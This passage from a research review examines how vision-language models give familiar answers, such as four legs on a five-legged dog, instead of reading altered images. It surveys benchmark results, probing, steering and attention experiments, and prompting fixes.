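| GPT-5 | 30.72% | Vo and colleagues |
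| GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | ByteDance Seed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% | ByteDance Seed |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 80.6% | ByteDance Seed |

Scores from different sources are not strictly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro has two scores that differ by 8 points, and the 60.3% that *SABRE* reports for Gemini 3.5 Flash is lower than ByteDance's figure for the older Gemini 3 Flash. Testers may have averaged the tasks differently or used different settings. But these differences are far too small to explain the rise from about 20% to over 70% in Google's Pro models. The average of 17.05% no longer describes the best models. As of early December 2026, no VLMBias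 scores appear to have come out for the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 families.

The newer scores are single numbers for the whole test set, so they don't show whether these models now count a dog's fifth leg. A model that answered every question correctly in five tasks and none in the other two would score 71%. The images have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training.

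### Small numbers and many more subjects

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides new images and tests one newer Claude model. It criticises VLMBias for including large numbers, which models may get wrong simply because they count badly. Its own dataset uses mostly small numbers and has 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, whereas the realistic pictures in VLMBias cover 91 animals and five logos.

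Google's image generator Nano-Banana drew each normal picture and then edited it, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. Alzahrani and colleagues checked every pair by hand and regenerated the unclear ones. Their main test is multiple choice with four options. They avoided yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes".

Twenty-five people also saw each image in the dataset for a few seconds, and the most common answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Taking the most common answer hides individual mistakes, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower. The result still shows that the altered pictures are clear, and it covers more than legs, unlike the human study for VLMBias.

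The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the familiar number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and made other mistakes on 11.4%, so the familiar number accounted for 77% of their errors. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, it would have accounted for about a third. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing an option, their accuracy on the altered pictures was slightly lower, at 46.8%.

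Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on the normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below Gemma. The models answered without reasoning first, so these results may understate what Sonnet 5 can do in normal use. They do show that the failure persisted in at least some mid-2026 models, on images that were not part of VLMBias.

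On average, the models counted correctly for 20% of the altered bugs, 29% of the mythical creatures, and 82% of the houses and other buildings. They gave the familiar number for 73% of the bugs and 9% of the buildings. This fits the idea that the models rely on a prior, since insects have a fixed number of legs while houses vary in how many windows or doors they have.

The models' accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but their accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline. If the models were counting in both cases, larger numbers should have made the normal pictures harder too. Most likely, they often answered the normal pictures from memory, since recalling a larger number is no harder than recalling a smaller one.

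Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the familiar answer, and their results partly differ from those for VLMBias. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. Adding a name had lowered accuracy on VLMBias, but removing one may not help if the picture already makes the subject obvious. They also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points, much less than the 21 points from removing the backgrounds in VLMBias. One reason may be that, as they point out, an unblurred leg or feather still identifies the subject.

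The models in CounterCount were more likely to give the familiar number when the edit had removed a part, such as one of four legs (64% to 67% of the time), than when it had added one (22% to 36%). All the animals in VLMBias have an extra leg, so the 2025 models failed almost every time on the kind of change that the models in CounterCount were more likely to report correctly.

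## Altered scenes without counting, and questions with no picture at all

Most of the failures on counterfactual images so far involved counting or a small part of the picture, such as one leg or one stripe. Models also miscount ordinary things, so these tests can't show whether models give the familiar answer when there is nothing to count.

### Scenes with the roles reversed

Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, tested models on pictures whose main action is unusual. Their test set, CAIT, has 400 scenes with reversed roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. A language model wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom, and an image generator drew the unlikely version. People checked the sentences and the pictures. The models then chose which of the two sentences better described the picture, so guessing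 would score 50%.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five people, on average | 94.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% |
| Six open models that reason before answering | 54.5% to 68.3% |
| Eight open models that answer directly | 32.8% to 47.5% |

The commercial models' results fit the idea that models detect large anomalies but miss small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro never reported an animal's extra leg in the test by Vo and colleagues, but it chose the right sentence for nearly nine in ten of these scenes. The two tests are not closely comparable, because one of the two sentences described the exact unusual event to look for.

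The open models that answer directly chose the ordinary sentence more than half the time, even though the anomaly fills the picture. Ling and colleagues describe this as chance performance, but a model guessing on 400 pictures would almost always score between 45% and 55%. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 32.8%, so it was clearly biased toward the ordinary sentence.

A second test suggests that this model had often detected the unusual event. The model described each picture without seeing the two sentences, and a stronger model then chose a sentence from the description alone. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 70.7%. All eight open models that answer directly did better this way, seven of them by more than 20 percentage points. Their descriptions were often enough to identify the reversed roles, even when the same model chose the ordinary sentence when asked directly.

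Some of the written reasoning shows the same split. In one picture, a girl leads her father, who is riding a bicycle. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, worked out that the girl was guiding him and that the answer must be B, then answered A. Other models rejected the unusual event. Gemma 3 12B, for example, wrote that a toy mouse swatting a cat was "physically impossible" and chose the sentence in which the cat swats the mouse.

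Every picture in CAIT shows the reversed roles, and Ling and colleagues report no results for ordinary scenes. A model that always chose the odder sentence would score 100% without using the picture, so the commercial models' scores may partly reflect a default answer.

### Five kinds of alteration

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested both ordinary and altered pictures in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. Their test set, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 altered images covering counting and four other kinds of alteration, so it can show how much of the failure comes from counting. The questions are yes-or-no, multiple-choice or open-ended.

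Their main measure of error, which they call the prior-following error rate, is the same as the bias rate in VLMBias.

| What differs in the altered images | GPT-5, originals | GPT-5, altered | Claude Sonnet 4, originals | Claude Sonnet 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expected part is missing | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
| The number of parts or objects | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
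| A fashion logo or monogram | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| A feature of a common object, such as its colour | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| One region of a brain scan | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |
| Average | 78.3% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 46.6% |

On the altered images, 51.3% of GPT-5's replies and 51.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's were prior-matching. About 2% of each model's replies were wrong in another way or unclear.

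The failure extends beyond counting, but counting accounts for about half of the fall in both averages. Without it, GPT-5 would fall from about 75% to 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 67% to 53%.

The other four rows vary in how strong their evidence is. Outside counting, the clearest evidence that the models rely on a prior comes from missing parts, since both models did well on the originals and much worse when a part was gone. For the brain scans, Sun, Tu and colleagues copied the tumour region from one type of MRI scan into another type of scan of the same slice of brain, then asked whether the region matched its surroundings. This is weak evidence because the models did badly even with unaltered scans, so they may be unable to make the judgment.

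GPT-5 did better on the altered common objects than on the originals, possibly because the prompt reminded the model of the usual fact before asking the question. A model that took the reminder as a hint that something was wrong would do better on altered objects and worse on ordinary ones. Sun, Tu and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could, so the scores may understate what these models can do in normal use.

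### A reversed arrow in a software diagram

In practical work, an unexpected detail may be the mistake that someone wants the model to find. Software engineers draw UML class diagrams to show how the parts of a program relate. Each box represents a class, or type of object, and the arrows between boxes have fixed meanings. For example, an arrow with a hollow triangle at its tip runs from a class to the more general class it inherits from.

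Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, drew ordinary diagrams, such as one in which Dog inherits from Animal, and then reversed the arrow. The names, layout and question stayed the same, but the right answer changed. The prompt explained the notation and told the models to ignore what they knew about the names.

| Model | Usual arrow | Reversed arrow | Three classes, all arrows reversed |
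|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, on average | 69.1% | 35.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.0% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.1% | 86.1% |

Reversing the arrow lowered the open models' scores by an average of 33.48 percentage points and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 10 points, but barely changed GPT-5.4's. Adding a third class lowered all the scores, but the ordinary diagrams used for comparison have only two classes, so some of that drop may come from the more complicated picture.

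To find out which models could read the arrows, Cheng and colleagues replaced the names with initials, so that Dog and Animal became D and A. InternVL3.5-4B got only 12.40% of these questions right, so its failure on the reversed arrows isn't evidence of a prior. Four of the eight open models could read the labels and got at least half of the arrow questions right. Reversing the arrows in the diagrams with full names lowered these four models' scores by an average of 32.94 points, about the same drop as for the whole group. The 50% pass mark was low, though, so even these models may sometimes have misread the arrows.

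Two other results point to a prior rather than poor perception as the cause. Doubling the height and width of the images left the open models' loss at about 33 points. The loss also varied widely by relation. It was about 51 points for inheritance and for aggregation (one class is part of another), but only 8 for dependency (one class uses another). Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the names suggest a direction. They also note that the open models did badly on dependency to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

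### When the text suggests the wrong answer

The reminders in PriVE-Bench's prompts make wrong answers ambiguous, a problem several earlier tests share. Suppose a picture shows a car with square wheels, the prompt includes a reminder that cars have round wheels, and the model answers "round". The model may have failed to use the wheels in the picture, or it may have registered them and followed the text instead. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking neutral counting questions.

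The square-wheeled car comes from *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), whose test set includes 750 pictures that defy common sense. Each picture has one question whose answer is yes ("Does the car have square wheels?") and one whose answer is no ("Does the car have round wheels?"). The second question describes what is normally true, and a model that tends to say yes will tend to get it wrong whatever it sees. Across the whole test set, the ten open models said yes 69% of the time on average, although half of the answers should have been no. The models that said yes most often also had the lowest scores.

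Another part of the same test set shows how strongly text can influence a model. Liu and colleagues put a false description before questions about ordinary photographs and told the models to follow the image if the two disagreed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a model that gives the same answer to everything gets 0. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.443 on the photographs alone and 0.011 with the false descriptions. It scored 0.534 on the pictures that defy common sense, which had no descriptions, so false text hurt its performance far more than strange pictures did.

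Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, tried to separate the possible causes. One of their pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and the model has to judge two statements, one that it is holding a sword and one that it is holding a torch. Both judgments must be right, so always answering "true" doesn't help. The result counts only if the model has already passed three other checks:

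- It knows that the real statue holds a torch.
- It can tell that the statue is in the picture and that an umbrella, for example, is not.
- It accepts that the statue is holding a sword when a sentence in the prompt states this.

The last check rules out models that never contradict common sense. But the vision check covers only the statue, so a model could pass all three checks and still fail because it couldn't make out the sword.

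A more direct approach is to ask the same question with and without the misleading text. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) does this with 300 questions, each paired with one picture that fits the familiar answer and two that don't. PriVE-Bench has no such comparison in its main results, so some of GPT-5's answers that match its priors may come from agreeing with the prompt. That explanation doesn't work for the UML diagrams, because the prompt there included an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge.

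### Describing a picture that isn't there

In Phantom-0, the most extreme test of this kind, models receive questions about images but no images. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

A model could pass by replying that no image had arrived. GPT-5 read every reply and marked whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of replies that did neither:

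mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

On average, the models answered over 60% of the questions as if they could see an image. Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", an instruction common in tests of image understanding. This raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the appropriate details. These questions imply that an image exists, and the models may have learned to accept a question's premise. The ordinary chat versions of the models detected the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: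 1" largely removed this advantage.

The models did not always invent what is most common in the world. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, again stating that one image was attached. Most of the answers were diseases, and melanoma and a type of heart attack were among the most frequent. A prior can therefore reflect what usually follows such a question in writing, which may be quite different from what most moles or heart traces show.

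Models can reach correct answers in the same way. When Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from six image and video benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This figure overstates how much the models could infer from the questions alone, because it includes lucky guesses. On one microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, but random guessing among the five options would score 20%.

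Asadi and colleagues gave a stronger demonstration by training a small language model that cannot take images as input on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

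None of this means that models ignore images when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. It does mean that a detailed description is poor evidence that a model used the picture. What matters is how much more likely the description is with the picture than without it:

strength of evidence = P(description | this image) / P(description | no image)

A report that a chest X-ray looks normal would fit many X-rays, and GPT-5 produced such a report without being given one, so the ratio may be close to 1. If a model correctly reads a licence plate in a photograph, the ratio is enormous, because a model would almost never guess the number. The same applies to altered pictures. A model is unlikely to say that a dog has five legs unless it has used the picture, but it could describe four legs in detail without looking.

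## Where inside the model the visual evidence goes unused

Unlike a model that describes an image it never received, a model given a picture of a five-legged dog has visual evidence, at least in the pixels, but may still answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has. The answer alone doesn't show where in the model the evidence went unused. Even the patterns that Sun and colleagues found with VI-Probe, such as memory override, were inferred from answers.

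Researchers can also look for the visual evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between the picture and the answer. They need open models for this, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of GPT, Claude or Gemini. The models in these experiments are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose failures may have other causes.

### Where the evidence could go missing

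The vision encoder might never register the dog's fifth leg. It would then produce nearly the same vectors for pictures of four-legged and five-legged dogs, and no later part of the model could recover the difference. The encoder might instead register the leg, but the projector or the language model might lose the information. Or the information might reach the end of the model while the answer depends on something else, such as the knowledge that dogs have four legs.

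| Explanation | Can the leg count be read from the encoder's output? | Can it be read late in the language model? | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder never registers the leg | No | No | A better encoder |
| The information is lost on the way | Yes | No | A projector or language model that keeps more detail |
| The information arrives but goes unused | Yes | Yes | A change in how the language model uses what it has |

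All three explanations predict the same wrong answer, and more than one could be partly true.

### Reading the leg count from the activations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. The model itself stays unchanged. For each picture, researchers record a vector h at some point in the model, and the probe calculates

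P(five legs | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, using pictures with known leg counts. If the probe does well on new pictures, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell four legs from five. The probe is too simple to do much counting itself, so the activations must already contain this information in an accessible form.

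Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, which connects a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 0.5 billion. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 and tested them on 696. They recorded activation vectors at the encoder's output, after the projector, and at the language model's last layer, and averaged the vectors at each point into one. They repeated the test with the pictures cropped to the lower half, where the legs are, and with drawings of four or five plain rectangles.

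| | Animals, full picture | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after projection | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

A probe that guessed would score 50%. A probe on the encoder's output classified the leg count correctly for 95.26% of the full pictures, which rules out the first explanation for most of them. Accuracy fell to 89.08% at the last layer, so a little information may be lost on the way. But the model's own answers were right only 49.71% of the time, and it answered "four" in 99.43% of cases.

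Vo and colleagues interpret the decline across the three probes as a sign that the language model increasingly biases the activations towards the memorised answer. The other two columns give this little support, since the probe did about as well at the last layer as at the encoder on the cropped animals and was perfect on the rectangles. The large drop comes between the last layer and the answer.

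### What the probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information is present, but it does not show that the model could have used it. The probe learned its weighted sum from thousands of labelled examples, and the language model may never compute anything like it. The probe also used an average over positions, whereas the model produces its answer from the vector at the last token position. The probe could therefore have found the leg count in the vectors at the image positions even if that information never reached the last position.

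The probe might also have detected something other than legs. As in VLMBias, the images of five-legged animals were edited from images of normal ones. Editing can leave faint traces, and a probe would learn to use them if they separated the two groups. This objection applies less to the rectangle results, which show that the encoder can register the difference between four and five simple shapes.

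A more serious problem is that weak counting alone could explain most of the gap between the last probe and the answer. There is no well-known number of rectangles that a drawing should contain, so the model had no such prior to rely on, yet it got only 65.52% of the rectangles right. The gap was 34 points for rectangles, compared with 39 points for animals.

The results for cropped pictures support the same conclusion. Cropping reduced the share of "four" answers from 99.43% to 78.30%, but accuracy fell too. If half of the animals had four legs, as the 50% guessing rate implies, the model must have miscounted the legs of at least 16% of the four-legged animals as well. It recited the usual answer less often but still couldn't count the legs reliably. As with the Go boards, giving the usual number is the best strategy for a model that can't count.

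The experiment is therefore good evidence that this small model failed to use information it had, but weaker evidence that the prior caused the failure. It doesn't show whether a larger model that counts rectangles correctly would fail in the same way.

### When the picture wins

Models don't always give the familiar answer. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured 575 everyday objects, such as a strawberry turned blue, while keeping the original texture and shading. They also made 877 pictures that reversed the usual relative sizes of two objects, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. The larger object was 250 pixels across and the smaller one 80.

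Three open models of about 7 billion parameters were tested with two kinds of question. One kind is about the picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and the other is about objects in general, such as "What color are most strawberries?" If the picture shows a blue strawberry, the right answer is "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second.

| Colour questions | LLaVA-Next | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
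|---|---|---|---|
| "This", normal picture | 82.09% | 85.22% | 86.78% |
| "This", altered picture | 81.74% | 83.65% | 82.61% |
| "Most", normal picture | 84.17% | 87.13% | 84.52% |
| "Most", altered picture | 37.91% | 47.48% | 43.30% |

Changing the colour barely affected the answers about "this" strawberry. When asked about strawberries in general, however, the models often gave the colour in the picture, which is the reverse of their error on five-legged dogs. The pattern was similar for size, where accuracy on "this" questions fell by 4 to 8 points.

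Golovanevsky and colleagues used *early decoding* to see when the altered colour in the picture became more probable than the familiar one. Normally, only the last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. Early decoding applies the same final calculation to an earlier layer's vector, which roughly shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For "this" questions, the altered colour was already much more probable by the middle layers. For "most" questions, the familiar colour was often more probable at first, but the altered one became more probable in the final layers. In LLaVA-Next, the more probable colour changed at least once across the layers in 58% of the colour examples, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. These layer-by-layer results are approximate, because earlier layers may represent information in a form that the final calculation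 doesn't decode correctly.

### Pushing the answer with a steering vector

Golovanevsky and colleagues then tried to change the outcome with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. They gave the model each altered picture twice, once with the "this" question and once with the "most" question. Each time, they recorded the vector h at the last text token in a given layer. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over all D pictures:

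S = (1/D) × Σ (h_this − h_most)

Both runs use the same picture, so S mainly captures the effect of asking about this object rather than about most objects. They added S to the last token's vector in several consecutive layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, to push the model towards the picture, and subtracted it to push the model towards the familiar answer.

| Average over three models | Colour answers flipped | Size answers flipped |
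|---|---|---|
| From the familiar answer to the picture's | 92.5% | 74.6% |
| From the picture's answer to the familiar one | 53.4% | 41.7% |

The second row is calculated from the results for each model. These shares cover only inputs that the model first answered wrongly, so they don't count right answers that steering might have made wrong. The vectors also came from the same collection of pictures, so the flip rates might be lower on new ones.

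Steering is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the answer. When steering made a model give the picture's colour, the later layers must have been able to use information about that colour. But the vector S was built from a change in the question. Someone who asks how many legs "this animal" has is already asking about the picture, so S might not help there. The experiment included no counting questions.

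### Why colour and counting come out differently

A blue strawberry is blue nearly all over, so a model can name its colour without locating or counting anything. A fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture, and it affects the answer only if the model also keeps track of the other four. The visual evidence for an unusual colour is therefore likely to be stronger than the evidence for an unusual count. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

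odds of five legs, given the picture = prior odds of five legs × P(picture | five legs) / P(picture | four legs)

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against five legs. If the picture is 20 times more likely with five legs than with four, the odds are still 50 to 1 in favour of four. If it is 10,000 times more likely, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of five. Nobody has shown that vision-language models calculate these odds, but the example shows how the same prior could outweigh the visual evidence in one picture and not in another.

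It also suggests another reading of the probe results. On an even mix of pictures, a probe that is right 89.08% of the time provides evidence of roughly 8 to 1. That is plenty in a test where half of the animals have five legs, but far too little to outweigh what a model has learned about real dogs. A model that says "four" may therefore have used the visual evidence but given it too little weight to change the answer. People who look at the same picture for two seconds have much stronger evidence and nearly always answer correctly.

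Other tests fit this account. In PriVE-Bench, GPT-5 did far better on altered features of common objects, such as their colour, than on altered counts. The prior may also be weaker for colour. Golovanevsky and colleagues included some objects because at least 30% of people in an earlier survey had listed the colour as a typical feature, whereas almost everyone would say that dogs have four legs. Their pictures also had white backgrounds, and removing the background improved accuracy on VLMBias.

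### Where the models direct their attention

In each layer, a language model updates the vector at one position with a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The weights are called *attention*. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate their own weights from scores z:

weight on position j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k)

High attention to the image tokens that cover a dog's legs means the model is copying more information from those positions. The attention weight doesn't show what that information is, so a model could attend strongly to five legs without copying how many there are.

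Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured attention on ordinary questions about pictures, with nothing altered. On average, each image token received less attention than each text token in every layer, but the image tokens' share grew in the deeper layers. The researchers then used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each picture that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the box received much more attention than the other image tokens, even when the model answered wrongly. This held for several families of open models.

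The result counts against the idea that these models answer wrongly simply because they attend to the wrong part of the image. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model may rely on associations learned from text instead, or that it may use the image poorly, just as language models sometimes fail to use facts in a document they have been given. They base these suggestions on earlier research and don't test them against each other. A third possibility is that the model attended to the right place but couldn't resolve the detail.

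Vo and colleagues found a similar mismatch on altered pictures when they mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it produced its answer. On an Audi logo with five circles, the model attended strongly to all five but answered "4". They present this and other attention maps as examples, without measuring how often the mismatch occurs.

The images in CounterCount allow a more systematic test, because Alzahrani and colleagues marked where each image was altered. They measured how much attention the last token paid to the image tokens covering the altered parts, averaged over heads and divided by the number of tokens. These image tokens received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma 3 4B. This is compatible with the findings on ordinary pictures, because a model that answers wrongly can still attend to the right region more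 than to its surroundings, even if it attends to that region less than when it answers correctly.

More attention might have caused the correct answers, or clearer pictures might have caused both. To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention directly by adding log α to the scores of the relevant tokens, with α set to 2 or 3. This multiplies the tokens' weights by α before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the legs had 2% of the attention and α was 3, they would get about 5.8%. All versions changed only the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that already focused most on the marked parts, and some also blocked attention to the rest of the image.

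Across 14 open models, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.3 percentage points and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. This supports a causal role for attention, since the change gave the models no new visual information. But the effect is small compared with the 42-point difference between normal and altered pictures, and Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention to the altered parts, at least in the form they could correct, seems to be a minor cause of the failure.

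The steering experiment also suggests that the amount of attention to the image matters less than what the model does with the information. Steering towards the image flipped 71.4% of Janus-Pro's answers to the size questions, although it raised attention to the image by at most 2.4%. In LLaVA-Next, steering raised attention to the image by up to 40% on colour questions, compared with 13% for changing "most" to "this".

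### Asking about each step separately

Another approach doesn't need access to activations. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill in a missing word in a caption, then asked simpler questions about the same picture. In one example, women are playing soccer on a beach and men are playing volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a model that relies on the text alone may write "volleyball".

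Fang and colleagues divided the task into four stages. The model first had to say whether anyone was playing soccer. It then had to confirm that the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball. Next, it had to reject the false statements that the women were playing volleyball and the men soccer. Finally, it had to supply the missing word. The researchers describe these stages as a way to diagnose errors, not as steps that the model goes through internally.

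The analysis uses only captions in which the model guessed a word wrong from the text alone. In the "biased" cases, the model kept the wrong word after receiving the picture, and in the others it corrected the word. The table gives averages over four models.

| Question | Biased cases | Corrected cases | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the right activity in the picture? | 81.8% | 91.6% | 9.8 |
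| Who is doing what? | 83.6% | 94.3% | 10.7 |
| Can the model reject the false statements? | 24.1% | 57.8% | 33.7 |

In the biased cases, the models usually answered "Yes" when asked whether the women were playing soccer, but they also tended to answer "Yes" when asked whether the women were playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues conclude that rejecting misleading cues is a critical stage. But a tendency to answer "Yes" would produce much the same scores. The right answer is "Yes" to all the questions in the first two rows and "No" to those in the third, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The high scores in the first two rows are therefore weak evidence that the models had identified who was playing which sport.

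Once they had answered all the simpler questions correctly, five models chose the right word in about 90% to 98% of cases. Few failures on this task therefore came from a model that had everything it needed and went wrong only in the final answer. Such failures were somewhat more common when the text strongly favoured the wrong word. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the model, given only the text, had assigned its wrong guess at least 99 times the probability of the right word. Some of these groups had only about 50 cases, so the individual differences are uncertain.

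Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the text's influence without changing what the captions described, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". This could correct the model's answer for the missing word while its answers to the simpler questions stayed the same. They built these examples to show that this can happen, not to estimate how often, and they note that rewording a caption changes more than the strength of the prior.

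### Measuring how much an answer depends on the text

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a score for how much text influences a single answer. The score uses *Shapley values*, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's result among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the players are the question's tokens and regions of the image, and the researchers remove a player by hiding it from the model.

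The "result" is how close the model's answer comes to the one it would give from the text alone. For a set of players S,

v(S) = KL(text-only answer ‖ answer with no players) − KL(text-only answer ‖ answer with S)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A positive v means the players in S move the answer towards the text-only answer.

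In a simplified case, the two players are the whole question and the whole image, and v is 0.8 for the question alone, 0 for the image alone and 0.2 for both. The question adds 0.8 if it is added first and 0.2 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The image adds 0 if first and −0.6 if second, so its value is −0.3. The question moves the model towards its text-only answer, and the image moves it away. The final score is the average value of the text tokens, minus a credit when the image moves the model away from that answer, so a high score means that the text dominates.

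The main test used VLind-Bench pictures that defy common sense, such as the Statue of Liberty with a sword. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues pooled 7,578 answers from nine open models and sorted them by score into ten equal groups. Accuracy was 96% in the lowest-scoring group and 15% in the highest-scoring group. The rank correlation between score and correctness was −0.568 overall and ranged from −0.17 to −0.73 within individual models.

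Part of this correlation is built into the test. The statements deliberately conflict with common sense, so the text-only answer is usually wrong. Because each question has only two options, an answer that stays close to the text-only one is usually wrong too. On two sets of ordinary yes-or-no questions, the score was a much weaker predictor of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors. Given one wrong and one right answer, it would rank the wrong one higher about 63% or 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

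The score also can't show where inside the model the failure occurs. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues state that it measures reliance on text and doesn't explain why vision fails. The score can be high because the model can't make out the sword or because it registers the sword but doesn't use it. In both cases, the answer comes mainly from the text.

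## What makes models answer from the picture

Steering a model or boosting its attention requires access to its activations, which users of commercial models don't have. They can still change the prompt, the picture or the tools the model can call, and developers can change the training. Researchers have tried most of these, largely on models from 2025.

A model may score higher on altered images only because its default answer has changed. Ruling this out requires results on ordinary images, which several of the tests below don't include.

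### Instructions

Vo and colleagues added an instruction to every VLMBias question. It began "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and told the model to use only what was visible. This raised the five models' average accuracy by 1.87 points, from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking the models to double-check their first answer raised average accuracy by 2.70 points. Neither method raised any model's accuracy by more than 4.27 points.

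Spelling out the procedure helped even less. For the animals, prompting the models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total raised accuracy from 2.12% to 2.80%. This may be because a model can write out these steps and still list the usual four legs.

Warning the models worked somewhat better. In CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were digitally altered and that the counts might be unrealistic. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. The warning had little effect on the normal pictures, so the models were not just giving odd numbers more often. People scored about 97.5% with or without the warning.

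The largest change came in VI-Probe, where Sun and colleagues added a long instruction to the system prompt, the part of the input that sets general rules for the model. They instructed the model to judge by "direct visual perception", set aside prior knowledge, and weigh the evidence for "equal" and "not equal" before answering. They report results only for the 11 illusions of size and length. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 63.97 points on the altered versions of these illusions and fell by 84.30 points on the originals.

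| Accuracy without → with the instruction | Originals | Altered illusions | Average of the two | Equal targets, no inducers | Unequal targets, no inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35% → 14.05% | 1.98% → 65.95% | 50.2% → 40.0% | 100% → 100% | 59.92% → 65.37% |
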